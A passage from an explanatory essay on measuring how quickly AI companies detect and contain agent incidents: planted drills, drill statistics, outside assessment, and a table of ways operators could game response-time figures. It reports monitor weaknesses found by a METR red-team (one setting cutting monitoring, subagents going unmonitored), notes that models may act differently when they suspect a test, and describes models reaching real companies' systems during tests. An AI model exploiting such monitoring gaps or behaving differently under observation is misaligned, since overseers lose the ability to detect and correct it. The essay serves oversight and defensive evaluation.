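The remaining weakness is that the monitor can miss incidents. If it misses one in ten, that incident could reach about 50 agents in four hours, and a faster response to alarms wouldn't help. The firm adds a rule that doesn't depend on recognising harm. Once 15 agents have opened the same new note, no more can open it until a person approves. The instruction could still spread if agents copy it into their own notes, so the firm includes such copies in its tests.

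### Planting incidents

A firm can test whether it meets its limits by planting harmless incidents, since waiting for real ones would take too long. Pistillo and colleagues cite two American precedents. Airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know. For AI companies, they propose planting flaws such as a backdoored code change across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

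Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review by planting failures in recorded agent runs. Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who handle the alarms. The first drills may therefore reveal more about the staff than about the monitor.

To run a drill in the 500-agent firm, an organizer could plant a marked instruction that tells agents to send dummy records to an address the firm controls. The records belong to no one, and the organizer can end the exercise at any time. A separate log captures the times of the first dummy record sent, the first alarm about it, the decision, and the last dummy record to arrive. The total delay is the time between the first record sent and the last to arrive. Stopping an irreversible action after it has happened earns no credit, as in the scoring rule that Gu and colleagues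 used.

Drills should happen at random times, including nights and weekends, without warning to the responders. Some should place a second copy of the instruction in another channel, so that freezing the obvious channel isn't enough. Others should make the monitor fail silently, to test whether the agents pause. Drills should also include harmless but unusual activity, so that a team can't pass every drill by stopping everything.

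Several drills should run at once, because alarms rarely arrive one at a time in a real outbreak. If 12 alarms arrive together and two responders each need 10 minutes per alarm, the last decision comes after an hour. That is more than twice the firm's limit, though a single alarm would take only 10 minutes. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes a test with simultaneous runs that compares the time to alert and stop an agent with the shortest time in which it could do harm.

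The number of drills limits what they can prove. If a team passes 20 out of 20, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%. It takes 59 consecutive passes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%. The firm could run 59 full drills in a year by holding slightly more than one a week, and it could test the monitor alone much more often because that needs no people. Results from before a major change to the agents or the monitor shouldn't count towards the 59.

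Drills probably make a system look better than it is, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test, and AI models may also behave differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a random sample of activity that raised no alarm. This provides a partial check and can reveal types of incident that nobody thought to plant in a drill.

### Bringing in outsiders

Outside assessors can find weaknesses that a company's own staff overlook. In a pilot in early 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored, and that the monitors missed the work of subagents (agents started by other agents) entirely. A timing test that used only ordinary sessions would have revealed neither problem.

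The pilot was part of a wider exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The published account of the attack on the monitors doesn't mention any test of how staff handled alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that future assessors examine the queues of flagged activity, the filters that discard flags, and the records of past incidents to see whether reviews were quick enough to prevent harm.

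They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because monitoring systems change too often for an annual visit to be enough. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host such assessors. The work can be expensive. The outside investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. A smaller firm could instead hire an assessor to choose the timing and content of its drills and check the logs from them, without hosting one permanently.

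Assessors also need the right to publish bad results. Pistillo and colleagues note that the most extensive independent assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and that its public version left out most of the decisive evidence. Timing results should be easier to publish, since a table of delays reveals little about how a model works.

### How a company could cheat

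A company under pressure to meet a timing target can improve its figures without containing anything sooner:

| Trick | Check |
|---|---|
| Start the clock when the activity surfaces | Find the first harmful action in the raw logs |
| Leave undetected incidents out of the results | Plant incidents and count every miss as late |
| Let a script acknowledge alarms | Time the recorded decision and read the reason given |
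| Dismiss alarms just before the limit | Have outsiders re-examine a sample of dismissals |
| Rate alarms as too minor for the limit to apply | Have outsiders rate a sample without seeing the original ratings |
| Declare containment early | Look for harm after the declared time |
| Plant only easy incidents | Let an outsider choose them |

Some of these distortions can occur without anyone intending to cheat. A tired responder who has 30 minutes to prove an alarm false may accept a weak explanation at minute 29. An engineer may raise the alarm threshold because staff are overwhelmed, and the average response time will improve even as the monitor misses more harm. Operators should therefore publish response times together with coverage and the number of false alarms.

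Even an honest reviewer can miss an incident if the list of sessions is incomplete. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 sessions, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had reached real companies' systems during tests. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January. Raftari recounts that the company found this case only when it examined sessions that the first review had left out. An auditor should therefore take the list of sessions from the system that launches the agents and compare it with what the monitor recorded.
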